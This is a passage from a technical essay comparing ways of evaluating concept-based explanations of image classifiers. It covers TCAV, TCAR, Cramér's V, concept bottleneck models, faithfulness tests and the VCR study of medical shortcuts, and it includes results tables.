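People answered correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the picture and the caption or chose the wrong one. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led people to the right answer, the other type did not.

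The experiment is good evidence against relying on people's impressions of saliency maps, but only weak evidence for TCAV. No workers received TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would have understood them better than saliency maps.

The result also matters for SECA, which uses SmoothGrad, one of the two types. In SECA, people answer an easier question. They describe what is in the bright areas, and SECA then uses V to estimate importance. This avoids some of the difficulty, but it does not help if the bright areas themselves are misleading.

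### Should sensitivity match how common a concept is?

Crabbé and van der Schaar judged TCAV scores by how well they matched the frequency of each concept in each class. They compared them with their own score, TCAR, which is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region of activation space.

A region can cover examples that no flat boundary would separate from the rest. Tigers and zebras both have stripes, for example, but tigers may lie close to lions and zebras close to cows. The classifier that finds the region compares each new activation with those of known examples and gives more weight to the known examples nearby, so its boundary can curve around several separate clusters. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained it on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without.

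Cramér's V and TCAV scores were computed at the penultimate layer for every pair of class and concept, then correlated with the share of each class's examples that contain the concept according to human labels.

| Data | Classes | Concepts | Correlation for TCAV | Correlation for TCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Heartbeats | 2 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Birds | 200 | 112 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

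Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. This is true of the association in the data, but it does not follow that TCAR better reflects how the network makes decisions, because TCAR does not depend on the class output. Replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers would ruin the predictions but leave every TCAR score at the penultimate layer unchanged.

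Their study of prostate cancer has the same limitation. They trained a network to predict whether patients would die of the disease and found that higher tumour grades had higher TCAR scores for death. The network's inputs included the two values from which doctors calculate the grade. Because patients with higher grades die more often, any layer that preserved those values would give a similar result, even if the last layer ignored the grade.

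A sensitivity score should therefore not have to match a concept's frequency. TCAR scores do not match V either. If wheels appear in every ambulance and every van, an accurate TCAR score for wheels is 1 for both classes, but wheels have no association with the predictions because they do not vary between the classes.

TCAV scores were unlikely to match the concept frequencies in the heartbeat data, because at the penultimate layer of a two-class network they are usually all 0 or 1. Such scores cannot distinguish a concept that occurs in 20% of a class from one that occurs in 60%.

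Even so, a large mismatch, such as the crow's yellow wings, can be a useful warning of a poor CAV, but a low correlation over thousands of pairs does not show which scores are wrong.

### Important concepts that are not in the picture

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines CAVs on the same collection of bird photographs. It does not evaluate TCAV scores. It tests post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which use CAVs to rebuild a classifier out of concepts. Such a model measures how far an image's activations extend along each of 112 CAVs, which gives one value per concept, and a single linear layer predicts one of 200 species from these values. A concept's contribution to a prediction is

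contribution = concept value × weight for the predicted species

The researchers checked whether the concept with the largest contribution was present in the image. According to the human labels, it was present in 49% of all test images and 55% of the correctly classified ones. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat".

They also checked whether the model found the concept in the right place, meaning that the part of the image where the concept was most active contained the centre of the matching body part.

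| Share of the image marked | Correct location for the top concept | Share expected for a random location |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The last column assumes that a body part is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture. Birds are usually near the middle, so even the small advantage over chance may be exaggerated.

The results for location are strong evidence that these CAVs respond to much more than the named body part. The results for presence are less conclusive, because the test does not separate real errors from explanations that correctly use a concept's absence. A concept with a value of −2 and a weight of −0.4 contributes +0.8, so its absence supports the prediction. If a model recognised redstarts partly by the lack of a white throat, the test would count it as wrong even though its explanation was correct.

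A third test compares each concept's weights across species with how common the concept is in each species. "Black eye" had a similarity of −0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. As with TCAR, this test uses frequency as the correct answer. If most species have black eyes, giving that concept a large positive weight for each of them would do little to help a classifier tell them apart. The researchers describe their metrics as sanity checks that do not directly measure how useful an explanation is.

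For TCAV, the benchmark mainly raises doubts about whether the concepts are named accurately. A TCAV score may correctly measure the network's response to a direction labelled "grey leg", but that direction may represent the whole bird rather than just its leg.

### Can an explanation reproduce the output?

In 2026, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, proposed a test that needs neither human labels nor planted clues. If an explanation is faithful, someone who knows its concepts and their importance should be able to calculate the network's output from them. For each class, their calculation is

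rebuilt output = Σ over concepts (importance × amount of the concept in the input)

They compare the rebuilt outputs with the real ones for all classes, not just the predicted one. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

The researchers checked the test itself by starting with a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the network's last layer, and then replacing parts of it with random values.

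| Explanation | Same predicted class | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own weights | 100% | 0 |
| Random importance scores | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importance scores | 1.3% | 0.883 |

In the middle row, the importance scores were random, but the explanation still led to the right class 97.5% of the time. Predicting the right class is therefore no evidence that the scores are right. An earlier test, from a method called ICE, doesn't use the importance scores in its calculation and gave a perfect result for this explanation too.

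Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had a difference in probabilities of 0.195, and the worst had 0.932. ICE reproduced the predicted class for 98.9% of the images, but its difference in probabilities was 0.628. Part of the reason is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, while the test applies them to images of every class. The test seems a little strict for a user who only wants to know why the network recognises ambulances as ambulances.

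They also criticise tests that delete important concepts and measure how much the network's performance falls. Covering a wheel with a grey patch may not remove every trace of the wheel, and it creates an image unlike anything in the training data, on which the network may behave unpredictably. This weakens the evidence from ACE, whose developers removed the five highest-ranked concepts and saw most predictions fail, because the patches themselves may have caused some of those failures. Repeating the test with patches of the same size in random places would help to separate the effect of the patches from the effect of losing the concepts.

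The study did not include V or TCAV scores, and its test works only at the last layer. Neither measure fits the formula well, because V has no sign and is not specific to one class, and the TCAV score ignores magnitude. Both measures are meant only to rank concepts, so failing to reproduce the output would not prove their rankings wrong.

### A ranking checked by intervention

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) compares a sensitivity score with measured effects. Large multimodal models take images and text as input and produce text. The researchers asked which visual concepts affect such a model when it classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant.

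The VCR method can test the 20,000 most common English words as concepts, along with medical terms. A separate model estimates how strongly each image matches each word, and a regression finds the direction in the activations that best predicts these estimates for each word. A word's score is the average sensitivity of the answer "malignant" to its direction. Unlike the TCAV score, it takes the size of each sensitivity into account.

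The researchers first tested VCR on drawings of simple shapes. They fine-tuned the model OpenFlamingo-4B on drawings in which a feature such as "red" or "square" was associated with the label to varying degrees, then measured how much the output changed when they changed the feature itself. Over 800 conditions, VCR scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured effects, so they account for about 28% of the variation in those effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The other two pairs concerned position, such as left and right, and showed no significant positive correlation.

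A purely correlational method, which uses only the concept estimates and the model's outputs, also worked well when the test images resembled the training images. The researchers expected it to fail when the two sets of images differ. They give the example of a model that detects pneumonia from the lungs in an X-ray. If an auditor's hospital puts a marker on most X-rays of patients with pneumonia, the marker will be associated with the model's predictions even if the model ignores it.

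One test used pairs of features. The first feature favoured the label in both the training and test images. The second counted against the label in the training images but appeared together with it in the test images. Because the model had learned to treat the second feature as evidence against the label, a correct explanation should give it a negative score. VCR did so in 92% of 60 cases, compared with 18% for the correlational method. Both methods almost always got the direction right for the first feature.

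The correlational method can give misleading results when features tend to occur together. Suppose feature A adds 2 to the output and feature B subtracts 1, and A is present in 90% of the test images with B and 10% of those without it. The average output is then 0.8 with B and 0.2 without it, so B seems to raise the output, although adding B always lowers it. If the model predicts the label whenever the output is above 0.5, B never changes a prediction. But if half of the images contain B, Cramér's V between B and the predicted label is 0.8.

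In this test, unlike in SECA's tests with planted clues, a concept can be associated with the predictions without supporting them. The result counts against any measure that relies on association alone, including V, when the annotated images differ from the training images. But the correlational method differed from V in using continuous estimates and giving signed scores, whereas V does not indicate direction at all.

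The test also supports average sensitivity more than it supports the TCAV score. Each experiment involved only two features, so the test does not show how well VCR would rank thousands of words. For the skin lesions, the researchers used the ranking to generate hypotheses, then checked them by altering the images by hand.

### Both measures on the same concepts

None of these experiments calculated both V and the TCAV score for the same concepts in one network. The medical study comes closest, but it used an average sensitivity instead of the TCAV score and a signed correlation instead of V.

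Some of the material for a direct comparison is public. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (Balayn, 2023) includes images of vehicles, pedestrians and fish, saliency maps for one model, and the concepts that annotators found in the salient areas. An analyst could calculate V from these labels and the model's predictions, and use the same labels to choose examples for CAVs. But the labels cover only the salient areas, so an image without the label "wheel" may still show a wheel and would make a poor negative example unless someone labelled the whole image first.

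Planted text would make the comparison easier to judge, because a program can add, remove or swap it without changing the rest of the picture. The analyst could train a network on pictures in which the time shown in the text indicates the class, then choose test pictures in which the colour of the text also indicates the class. Swapping the times and the colours separately would show how much each one changes the predictions, and the analyst could then check whether Cramér's V and TCAV scores rank the two in the same order.
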